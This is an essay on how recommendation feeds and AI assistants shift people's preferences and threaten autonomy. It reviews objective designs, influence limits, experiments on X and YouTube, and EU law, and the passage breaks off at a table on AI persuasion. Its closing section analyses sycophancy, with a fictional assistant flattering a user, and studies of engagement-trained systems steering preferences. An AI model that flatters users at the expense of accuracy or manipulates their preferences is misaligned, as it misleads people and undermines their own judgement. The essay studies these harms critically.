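| Constrained real-time reward | Her ratings at the time, allowing only policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would have without the feed | Reading |
| Myopic reward | Tonight's rating and nothing later | Reading |
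| Privileged reward | All evenings as rated by one self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | The best policies among those that every possible self rates at least as highly as no feed at all | Reading |

Five of the eight objectives favor reading, but none of them measures manipulation. If Lena had started out loving clips, a system serving her initial preferences would have kept her on clips and led her back if she drifted away. Serving initial preferences can also change people in ways they come to hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

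The other cautious objectives have drawbacks too. If a system's standard is how the person would have developed without it, it won't try to help her develop any better than that. ParetoUD allows the feed to influence Lena only if both her selves would approve, so in her case it permits nothing that she wouldn't have done without the feed. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples, which are tiny models with invented numbers, prove that each objective can fail but provide little evidence of how often it would.

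We also can't tell from the numbers whether a change is welcome. Suppose Lena is a music student, with pop songs in place of reading and symphonies in place of clips. She now values pop at 6 and symphonies at 2, and after the change she would value pop at 1 and symphonies at 9. Every total stays the same, but many people would want her to change. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that they could make the influence on Bob seem desirable by telling a different story about the same mathematics. They infer that a model's formal structure may not be enough to identify the right objective.

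Some of the comparisons also assume that Lena's two selves use the same scale. If her altered self's ratings were only a third as high, ten evenings of clips would score 29 by her ratings at the time, and reading would score higher. A judge can't determine from her clicks which scale is right.

### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move a person's preferences, whichever way it moves them. They call this constraint bounded influence, and it is part of their wider proposal, Constructive Alignment. They compare the preferences they would expect under the system's policy, $\pi$, with those they would expect under a baseline policy, $\pi_0$. With $d$ as a measure of distance, the divergence at step $t$ is

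$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The system must keep the sum of these divergences within a budget, $B$, and each single divergence within a cap, $\delta_{\max}$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t) \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t$$

If the preferences take the form of probabilities, one suitable distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Suppose that without the app's influence Viktor would have gone on reading as he did in January. The baseline for local news, sport and markets is then $P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. His reading in June is $Q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, and the average of the two is $M = (0.35, 0.3, 0.35)$. For $P$, the calculation is

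$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.35} + 0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.35} \approx 0.257 + 0 - 0.161 = 0.096$$

$Q$ contains the same numbers in reverse order, so it also gives 0.096. The divergence is the average of the two results, about 0.096 bits. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

The constraint has some odd consequences. Suppose the company checks Viktor every week, with a cap of 0.1 and a budget of 1. His change of 0.096 stays under the cap, but each check subtracts it from the budget again, so the budget runs out in the eleventh week. A change of the same size that lasted two weeks would use only 0.192, so a lasting interest uses more of the budget than a passing one. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so a jump of 0.096 in a single week would be allowed.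 Opposite changes can also cancel out. If a feed is equally likely to increase or decrease someone's taste for vegetables, his expected preferences may match the baseline exactly, although he is certain to change.

*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) anticipated the idea of measuring shifts from a baseline. It urged designers to estimate before launch how a recommender would change preferences, and to define a "trust region" of behaviour they believed to be safe. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed the method and tested it on simulated users. They designed these users to be more predictable when holding certain preferences, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift users towards those preferences. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement made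 the users' preferences converge.

Carroll and colleagues then trained another recommender, this time also rewarding choices that would have suited users' initial preferences and the preferences users would have developed with a random feed. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The score by initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and the score by random-feed preferences from −1.09 to 4.57. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but a company might disagree, since it is nearly 30 per cent. Because the method trades influence against engagement, a large enough gain in engagement could outweigh a large shift in preferences, whereas Kanwal and Tran's limits would forbid such a shift.

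A real company couldn't observe its users' preferences and would have to estimate them from past behaviour. Carroll and colleagues tested this too. Their estimates ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly but overrated the unpenalised one. When it was trained on estimated users, its true combined score was 3.36, but the estimate was 7.17. An auditor might reasonably use such estimates to compare two designs, but should be careful about declaring either of them safe. Nobody yet knows how well the method would work on real people, whose preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

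### The same number for different changes

Viktor's 0.096 bits could result from good evidence. Suppose the app showed him an accurate report that his pension fund was failing, and he began reading about markets to decide where to move his money. If the government rescued the fund, he would go back to local news. He can explain the change and is glad he saw the report.

Or suppose that he has no investments and checks the price alerts compulsively. He checks them at funerals, knows that nothing depends on them, and has twice deleted the app and reinstalled it the same evening. His reading has shifted by the same amount in the same direction, but he fails the tests of reasons and endorsement, both of which the man with the pension passes. If he broke the habit by December and returned to his January pattern, the divergence between June and December would again be 0.096, because the measure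 is symmetric and gives the same value whether he loses control or regains it.

Autonomy can also suffer without any divergence. A third man opens the same mixture of stories in June as in January. In January he could put the phone down when dinner was ready, but in June he can't. An auditor who looked only at the mixture would miss this loss of control.

The size of a change therefore can't show whether an influence undermined someone's autonomy, but it can help a judge decide which changes to investigate. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggested in 2022 that designers flag large departures from safe shifts for a closer look. A company could also check its records for how people respond when circumstances change. The man with the pension has little reason to look at share prices on Sundays, when the stock exchanges are closed. If he stops looking and the other man keeps refreshing the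 page, that difference reveals more about their autonomy than the 0.096 bits they share.

### What to compare with

Any measure of influence depends on what would have happened otherwise. Viktor's January reading is a convenient baseline, but using it means attributing every change in his reading over the next five months to the app. If the markets crashed in April, people who had never used the app would also have read more about them. A better baseline would be the reading of similar people without the app. If their reading had shifted exactly as Viktor's did, his measured divergence would be zero. This comparison is weaker when nearly everyone uses the app, because users also influence their friends who don't.

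In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described an ideal baseline: the preferences a person would develop if he could take in all the available content and fully control his own development. Nobody can observe that, so they approximated it with a feed that chooses content at random. But a random feed also influences people. It would show Viktor news from towns he has never heard of, and he might lose interest in local news. If the random feed led him to open all three kinds of story equally often, his June reading would diverge from this baseline by only about 0.025 bits, roughly a quarter of the original figure, even though his behaviour in June would be the same.

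Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the context. In some contexts it may be minimal intervention, but for educational software it might be what a human tutor would do. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences already reflect harm, such as discrimination or addiction. One example is the girl who trained herself to stop wanting to go to university because her parents would pay only for her brothers. If the baseline were leaving her alone, an app that encouraged her to apply would count as influencing her a great deal, while one that confirmed her resignation would count as hardly influencing her at all.

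Whoever picks the baseline decides which influences count as normal. A regulator should choose it before seeing the results, and also try at least one other baseline. If a system looks harmless by one reasonable baseline and alarming by another, the regulator should report both figures.

### What the other constraints protect

Kanwal and Tran combine bounded influence, which limits the size of a change in preferences, with four other constraints, and the five express different ideas of autonomy. Bounded influence resembles a history condition because it concerns how a person came to have her preferences. But it measures only how far they moved, so a change that bypassed her judgement counts the same as an equally large one that came from a good argument.

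Reflective endorsement, a version of authenticity, limits how dissatisfied a person may be when she looks back from the preferences she ends up with. Beth, whose dean gave her a colleague's devotion to philosophy, would be perfectly satisfied. The constraint therefore has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because a system can satisfy either one by changing the person who will judge the system.

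Inner coherence, meaning little conflict between a person's passing wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values, also belongs with authenticity. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would have a lot of this conflict. A system could reduce the conflict by weakening either his craving or his wish to resist it, but weakening his wish to resist would only turn him into a willing addict. Honest advice can also create conflict, as when Tomas's daughter showed him accurate accounts and left him torn about his farm.

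Of the constraints on the list, epistemic integrity comes closest to rational self-governance. It rules out systems that are expected to increase the factual errors that shape what someone wants. It would rule out the company's deception of Connie about its investment plan. It wouldn't help the man who checks share prices at funerals, since he has no false beliefs about the prices. None of the constraints tests whether a person can still act on the reasons she recognises.

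The last constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, requires a system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants, including her ability to form different preferences later. It is closest to what Mackenzie calls self-determination, the freedom and opportunities a person has to shape her life. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) defends a similar idea, arguing that satisfying a preference a system has induced is not the same as the flourishing that goes with an informed commitment, which a person endorses on reflection and can revise. On this view, we should ask whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, and can refuse or leave.

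Kanwal and Tran call all five constraints meta-preferences, although designers would have to settle most of the details. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) uses the word for a person's preferences about her own preferences, and points out that users want some of the changes a recommender causes. Lena might set a high limit on changes in her taste in music and a low one for clips. That would respect her wishes better than one limit for everybody, but a feed that had already changed her could lead her to raise the limit on clips. A delay of a few weeks before any increase took effect would give her time to reconsider.

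## Judging recommendation feeds

To work out what the company could have done differently, a judge needs to know how its feed chooses what to show, not only how far a user's preferences have moved.

### How a feed ranks posts

Social media companies usually keep the details of their feeds secret, but Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, outlines four stages. First, moderation software removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. Next, in candidate selection, the system narrows the remaining posts, of which there may be millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. It then scores each of these, mainly by predicting how the user will engage with it. Finally, it re-ranks the list, for example to stop one account from filling the top of the screen.

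The predictions are based mostly on how similar users have behaved with similar posts, and nobody specifies what counts as similar. In 2018, Black Netflix users noticed that the service kept recommending films with several Black characters, and suspected that it was targeting them by race. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask users their race. The pattern had emerged from the data, and nobody could say for certain which categories the system had used.

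Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula from an earlier guide to recommenders by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. $P$ stands for a probability, and dwell time is how long the user spends looking at the post:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Value} ={}& 1\,P(\text{like}) + 3\,P(\text{comment}) + 10\,P(\text{share}) + 4\,(\text{expected dwell time})\\
&- 6\,P(\text{fake account}) - 7\,P(\text{low-quality news}) - 10\,P(\text{clickbait})
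\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the post is a friend's photo of a party. The predictions in this table are invented. Brown gives no unit for dwell time, so the table uses minutes.

| Term | Prediction | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Comment | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Share | 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Dwell time | 0.50 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Fake account | 0.01 | −6 | −0.06 |
| Low-quality news | 0.00 | −7 | 0.00 |
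| Clickbait | 0.05 | −10 | −0.50 |
| **Total** | | | **2.24** |

Most of the score comes from the half minute that the user will probably spend looking at the photo. The score is the same whether she spends that time enjoying her friend's good mood or wondering why nobody invited her. The penalties show that companies can build other values into the formula when they choose to, but it has no term for whether she would rather be doing something else.

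### Alice and the charge of manipulation

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) describes a recommendation feed on a fictional social network called Sharely. One evening Alice opens Sharely, sees many photos of her friends at parties and clubs, and grows dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. Then an advertisement for concert tickets appears. She clicks on it, finds a band she vaguely likes, messages her friend Brandon and buys two tickets. Sharely's owners train its algorithm to keep users on the site and get them to click on advertisements. The algorithm ordered the posts this way because people like Alice often click on this kind of advertisement after seeing this kind of photo, especially in the evening.

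Graff thinks it is hard to prove that Sharely manipulated her, though many people would say it did, because the standard accounts of manipulation depend on what the manipulator believes or intends. For Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards that the manipulator thinks they should meet. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of steering other people too much, in the wrong way or towards the wrong ends. She also requires intent, though it may be subconscious. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decisions.

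There is a good reason to require intention. Suppose Brandon knows nothing about Alice's mood and happens to invite her to the concert just after she has seen the photos. She may decide just as badly, but he hasn't manipulated her.

It is much less clear who at Sharely could have had the intention. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything beyond what its members intend, and companies' public statements are poor evidence of intent because companies control them so carefully. Every employee may be able to deny having foreseen the effect on Alice, even if the company as a whole could have foreseen it. The claim that the algorithm had intentions is even more controversial.

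Pepp and colleagues therefore drop the requirement. On their account, an influence can be manipulative only if its tendency to have a certain effect helps explain why it occurs. This distinguishes the two cases, because Brandon would have sent his message whatever mood Alice was in, whereas Sharely's timeline looks as it does because such timelines produce clicks. Graff considers this an improvement but objects that people usually can't explain what a deep neural network does. That objection seems too strong, because a judge who can't explain why Alice saw a particular photo can still know that the training rewarded whatever raised clicks. It is harder to show that the photos raised clicks by making her insecure rather than by reminding her that she enjoys concerts.

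Graff leaves open whether to call this manipulation and proposes looking at the risk instead. On this view, it is wrong to influence someone in a way that predictably puts their autonomy at risk if the influencer could refrain, unless something outweighs the wrong. Someone who exposes people to asbestos wrongs them even if nobody can prove that it gave any of them cancer. The proposal suits regulators, who seldom learn what a company's staff were thinking, and it covers feedback loops that nobody planned. But there is firm evidence that asbestos causes harm, while Graff offers examples and doesn't claim to have comprehensive evidence that feeds damage autonomy. Intention still matters to blame, because a company that set out to make teenagers insecure would have done something worse than one that did so through carelessness.

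### What a feed puts at risk

Graff draws on both standards of autonomy to describe the risk. A person has to be able to act for normative reasons, meaning facts that really count in favour of what she does, and her decisions have to cohere with her commitments and plans. Alice, for example, has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. She may have had equally good reasons to go dancing, but once she has decided, her reasons for studying French carry extra weight for her. She can change her mind, as long as she does so knowingly. One concert makes little difference, but Graff is concerned about Sharely drawing her away from her plans night after night.

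A feed can damage each of these by what it shows a user or by weakening the abilities she needs, so Graff identifies four kinds of harm:

| | Responding to reasons | Keeping to commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **What the user sees** | Fake news or misleading framing that she takes for a reason | A real reason that appears just when her mood exaggerates it |
| **What happens to her abilities** | Poorer attention or memory, so that she judges less well | Lower self-esteem, so that she gives up her plans under pressure |

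The evidence for the lower row is thinner. Graff cites a review that links heavy social media use to attention problems, but concedes that the findings on self-esteem are inconclusive, perhaps because people differ so much.

The account's most original part is its treatment of moods. Someone can put a person in a mood that makes a reason look stronger, or wait until she is in one. This isn't always wrong. In Noggle's example, a speaker describes starving children in Rwanda so vividly that his listener gives them the attention they deserve. Graff changes the story so that the listener has a limited sum for charity and has already decided, after long thought, to give it to nature conservation. If the speaker knows this and carries on, he makes it harder for the listener to keep to that decision.

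A human speaker can choose when to appeal to someone's mood, but a feed's algorithm exploits any mood that raises clicks. It also has much finer data for detecting moods, including scrolling speed and cursor movements. An internal Facebook document that leaked in 2017 described monitoring teenagers' activity to tell when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements, so the document is evidence only that the company thought it could detect such moods.

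Coherence is also a conservative standard if a judge applies it carelessly. The concert might lead Alice to a love of live music that she will be glad to have found. Graff allows for this by letting commitments change in response to experience. A judge therefore has to find out whether Alice gave up French or just never got round to it.

### Frustrated desires and self-discovery

Brown judges feeds by authenticity and reaches a more mixed verdict. He accepts Frankfurt's idea that people should act on the desires they want to act on, and adds that they must understand themselves well enough to know which desires those are.

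In his view, feeds frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour, which doesn't show whether a person wants the desire he is acting on, as with Viktor's price alerts. A man who stops for twelve seconds at a video he thinks is a waste of time will get more videos like it.

Brown also cites an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Their screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they want to. It doesn't show how much of the excess is due to ranking, since people can also overuse a chronological feed.

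Brown's conclusion that these feeds misalign people's wants "by design" goes slightly too far. If clicks are a poor guide to second-order desires, a feed will satisfy those desires only where they happen to match what people click on, but the two may match quite often.

Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and seldom thinks about his attraction to men. Hao's feed keeps showing him posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people, so he wonders whether he behaves like them online and begins to explore a side of himself he had neglected. Similarly, the BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist.

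The philosopher Casey Doyle thinks there is something wrong with relying on an algorithm to tell you what you want, because its output is based on what other people in some group are like, and what you want is up to you. Brown answers that Hao and House didn't do this, since the recommendations raised a question that they then answered for themselves. That seems right, and a friend's chance remark can have the same effect.

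The danger is that people answer the question from a false premise. Brown's other character, Farah, thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, but her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She infers that she must still behave like one and cuts down contact with her conservative relatives. In fact, she sees the posts mainly because of where she lives. Her decision responds to reasons and expresses something she cares about, but it rests on a mistake that the feed encouraged and she could not check.

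### What the experiments measured

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how closely what people engage with matches what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two timelines mixed together in random order.

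The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about those opponents, by 0.17. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, participants rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Earlier tests at Twitter had found that the ranked timeline kept people on the site longer. So Brown's complaint holds for politics but looks weak for the rest of what people read.

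This experiment measured which tweets people said they wanted and how they felt just after reading. Because it did so only once, it can't show that ranking changed anyone's preferences. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed gave 4.7 percentage points more weight to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president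 favourably. On an index of all the political questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Their party loyalties and their dislike of the other side didn't measurably change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Data on the accounts people followed suggest that this is because users still followed the accounts they had found through the algorithm after switching it off. Users who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand may have differed in other ways, such as a stronger wish for control, and Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out that this partly explains why switching on and switching off had different effects.

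Here the time spent on X and the accounts followed are behaviour. The opinions on Trump and Ukraine mix beliefs with likes and dislikes. The ranking of issues comes closest to a want, since it concerns what people would like the government to deal with. But someone may move crime up her list only because she now believes there is more of it.

The third set of experiments found much less. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a website they built to look like YouTube. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version covering three of the studies, describes the method. Participants answered a survey and returned a week later to watch real YouTube videos about gun control or the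 minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. For some people, most of the recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others they were split evenly between the two sides.

The slanted recommendations changed people's behaviour (which videos they watched and how long they stayed) but had "no detectable polarizing effects" on their attitudes. Those attitudes include views on policy, which combine beliefs about what a policy would do with wishes about what should happen.

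These results don't contradict those from X. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and had no chance to build a list of accounts to follow. Liu and colleagues warned in the earlier version that their design couldn't detect the effects of long exposure or effects on especially susceptible people. The results do count against the idea that one evening of slanted recommendations will reliably change someone's politics.

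*The Power of Algorithms to Redefine Human Autonomy* (Cadelo, 2024) summarises experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues as evidence that recommendations can change simple likings. People watched a television episode or read jokes and rated them after seeing a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them. Their ratings moved towards the predicted ones, even when the researchers had made the predictions up. The predictions may have changed how much people enjoyed the episode, or they may have changed only the ratings people wrote down.

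None of these studies tested autonomy. The shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X could have come from good arguments or from hours of repetition. The mix of posts on X may still bear on autonomy. Posts from news organisations made up about 27 per cent of the chronological feed and 11 per cent of the algorithmic one, so people using the algorithmic feed had fewer reports to check the activists' claims against. It would take a separate test to show whether this left anyone less able to judge.

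### Sharely under the five questions

Suppose that, four months after the concert, Alice goes out three nights a week. She no longer opens her French book, though she still pays for the course. She asks a judge whether Sharely is to blame.

The judge starts with reasons. Alice stays at home when she is ill or short of money, and she left one party early because she had to give a talk the next morning, so she responds to her own reasoning. But when he asks why she goes out so much, she says that her friends are out nearly every night, which isn't true. Brandon, for example, goes out about twice a month. Sharely shows her photos of parties because she lingers on them, and people rarely post photos of evenings at home. She does considerably worse if the judge considers the reasons she actually has, and not only those she believes she has.

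Frankfurt's test of endorsement and Graff's test of coherence are both about whether Alice's wants are her own. She passes Frankfurt's, which is about her attitude to going out, because she is glad that she wants to go out and would be sorry to lose the taste for it. She fails Graff's, which is about how going out fits with everything else she has set out to do, because she never decided to give up French and still tells people that she is learning it.

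The tests also give different results when applied to Alice's history. The company's records show that ticket advertisements usually followed party photos on evenings when she was scrolling slowly. When the judge tells her this, she is annoyed about the timing but doesn't disown her interest in the concerts, so she passes Christman's revised test. His original test depends on whether she would have resisted at the time. Alice thinks she would have closed the app. If so, she fails that test.

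To find out what Sharely changed, the judge shows her how often her friends really go out. Within a month she is going out once a week and studying French on two other evenings. Most of the change was therefore in her beliefs. She had always wanted to keep up with her friends, and Sharely had misled her about what that took. She still enjoys her one night out now that she knows the facts, so the judge shouldn't count that night against the feed.

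The answers conflict, so the verdict depends on its purpose. They don't justify restricting Alice, who manages her life well enough, but they are a reason to change the feed. The company could stop placing ticket advertisements after photos that make people feel left out, and Alice's enjoyment of the concerts doesn't excuse the practice. But one user's experience is weak evidence about a feed that millions use. Her friends' party photos would also appear on a chronological feed, so some of the false impression comes from what her friends post. The judge could use Milli and colleagues' method of comparing ranked with chronological timelines for many users, and ask them after each how often they think their friends go out.

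### Controls, explanations and stated preferences

The simplest remedy is to give users more control. Brown discusses surveys that ask people what they want to see, recommenders that users could talk to, and "middleware", which would let outside organisations, such as a group of universities, replace the platform's ranking with their own. Any of these could help a man who watches videos he despises. The main difficulty is that most people ignore the controls they already have, although nobody knows whether they would ignore better ones.

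The experiment on X suggests another difficulty. If people keep following the accounts an algorithm led them to, switching it off later won't restore the feed they would have had without it. A choice between feeds is probably worth more when someone opens an account than three years later. A company could also offer to list the accounts a user found through recommendations, so that she can drop those she no longer wants.

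Control can also get in the way of self-discovery. House would never have asked for a sapphic playlist. Brown proposes that the system show users the patterns it has detected and let them choose whether to get more of the same. This respects their choice without confining them to what they already know they like, but such a message about their sexuality would alarm some people, particularly on a shared screen.

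An explanation that she was seeing conservative posts because of her neighbourhood would have kept Farah from drawing conclusions about herself. "Users like you engaged with this" would not have been enough, because "like you" could mean people who behave as she does or people who live nearby. Brown distinguishes between recommenders that are understandable from the start and those that add an explanation afterwards to a model nobody understands. An explanation added afterwards may sound convincing without giving the real cause.

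In Graff's example, Facebook explains an advertisement for bath bombs partly by saying that the user has interacted with pages about hair care. It doesn't explain why the advertisement appeared when it did, and for Alice the timing mattered most. If Sharely told her that her activity showed an interest in livelier evenings, she could consider whether she wanted them, which would make her choice more responsive to reasons. But she might agree and still neglect her French, so an explanation does less for coherence. Moderation is narrower still, because moderators can remove falsehoods but can't protect each user from her own weak moments without invading her privacy to learn what they are.

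Platforms could also rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. These were less angry and less partisan than the tweets Twitter had picked. However, nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the participant's opponents and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before.

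Such a feed does well on authenticity, since people get what they say they want, but it may do worse on rational self-governance, because they meet fewer people who could tell them they are wrong. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility to opponents fell sharply without users seeing more from their own side. The result is promising, but the pool held only twenty tweets, and the designers, not the users, decided that hostility was bad. Stated preferences, like Lena's limits on influence, can also reflect changes that a feed has already made.

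In *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, Del Valle and Lara (2023) propose designing for both competence and authenticity from the start, and apply the idea to an imaginary recommender. Designing for both fits the evidence better than relying on a single remedy, since ranking by stated preferences serves one standard and explanations mainly serve the other. The combination has yet to be tested on real users.

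### What European law requires

Three articles of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) correspond roughly to these remedies. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The words "or otherwise" allow a regulator to act without proving manipulation, much as Graff recommends. But the ban doesn't cover practices that EU consumer or data protection law already governs, and lawyers can argue about whether ranking posts is part of an interface.

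Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count for more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch easily at any time. If Alice read the terms, which few people do, she would learn that Sharely considers how long she looks at a photo, but not why she saw that particular photo at ten at night.

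Article 38 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. This option doesn't have to be chronological or the default. A feed of whatever is most popular in the country could satisfy Article 38 and still be full of posts that make people angry.

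The European Commission's cases on addictive design also rely on other parts of the Act, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta, over Facebook and Instagram, that May. In August 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a TikTok Lite programme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main design breaches the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. TikTok rejected the finding. The company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. If that decision confirms the breach, the Commission can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

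In that case, the Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These signs are relevant to whether users can stop when they have reason to, but they don't distinguish a teenager who hates how the app affects her nights from one who is happy with it. A regulator concerned with autonomy would have to ask teenagers how they feel about their use of the app, though one concerned with health may not need to.

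## Judging AI assistants

Sharely could show Alice a photo of a party, but it couldn't tell her why she should go or answer her when she said she had French to study. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can do both, and will make the decision itself if the user asks it to. People often explain their thinking to an assistant, so its records give the judge much more evidence than clicks alone. But an assistant can also influence a person through her reasoning, and the judge can't assume that an influence respects her reason just because it looks like an argument.

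Joan, a fictional user, looks after her mother, who has dementia, at home. Her sister thinks their mother should move to a care home, and she and Joan have quarrelled about it. Joan talks it over with an assistant most evenings. The assistant could take her side, argue her out of her position, or end up making her decisions for her.

### Sycophancy

At a family lunch, Joan accused her sister of only wanting the house. That night she asks an AI assistant whether she went too far, and it replies that she has carried the whole burden for years and had every right to speak up. This is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The reply doesn't change what Joan cares about, but it stops her wondering whether she was unfair.

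In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave eleven leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of the writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. An assistant can also flatter people while contradicting them. If Joan writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the assistant says she did what was right for her, it has rejected her claim but told her what she hoped to hear.

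Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined being the wrongdoer in a dispute from the forum and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. On a seven-point scale, those who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and were 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, at 1.04 and 0.49 points. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

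These results show influence on what people thought and intended immediately afterwards, but nobody checked whether they went on to apologise. Because the experiments compared two assistants, part of the difference may be due to the critical assistant convincing people that they were wrong. In an exploratory analysis of the replies, the sycophantic assistant was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which is the finding most relevant to autonomy. With that assistant, Joan would be judging her sister without her sister's side of the story, much as Alice judged her friends' social lives from party photos.

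People who have heard only one side may still be able to listen to the other. To test whether flattery damages that ability, researchers could afterwards give participants a new reason, such as a message from the other person explaining that he was in hospital that week. If the flattered participants gave it less weight than those who weren't flattered, sycophancy would have weakened their responsiveness to reasons.

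By the standard of authenticity, it matters whether people want an assistant that flatters them, as well as whether they enjoy it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI. Forty-nine per cent asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter requested. Many people may therefore be like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, enjoying flattery that they would rather not be offered. But Cheng studied different people, and the instructions averaged only 40 words, so they record what came to mind first. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

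It would be better to ask Joan, in a calm moment, whether she wants the assistant to tell her when she has been unfair. If she does, its flattery goes against her second-order desire even when she enjoys it. If she says she has enough critics and wants one place where somebody takes her side, she wants the flattery, and the judge can object only to the reasons the assistant hides from her.

### Persuasion

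Suppose the assistant instead argues that Joan's mother would be better off in a care home. It talks about falls, broken nights and Joan's bad back, and answers each objection she raises. After an hour Joan agrees, although she once promised her mother never to put her in one. A sound argument can lead a person to give up something she loves without undermining her autonomy, as Tomas's sale of the farm showed. Any complaint has to be about how the argument persuaded her.

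*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The table compares the shifts in agreement with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

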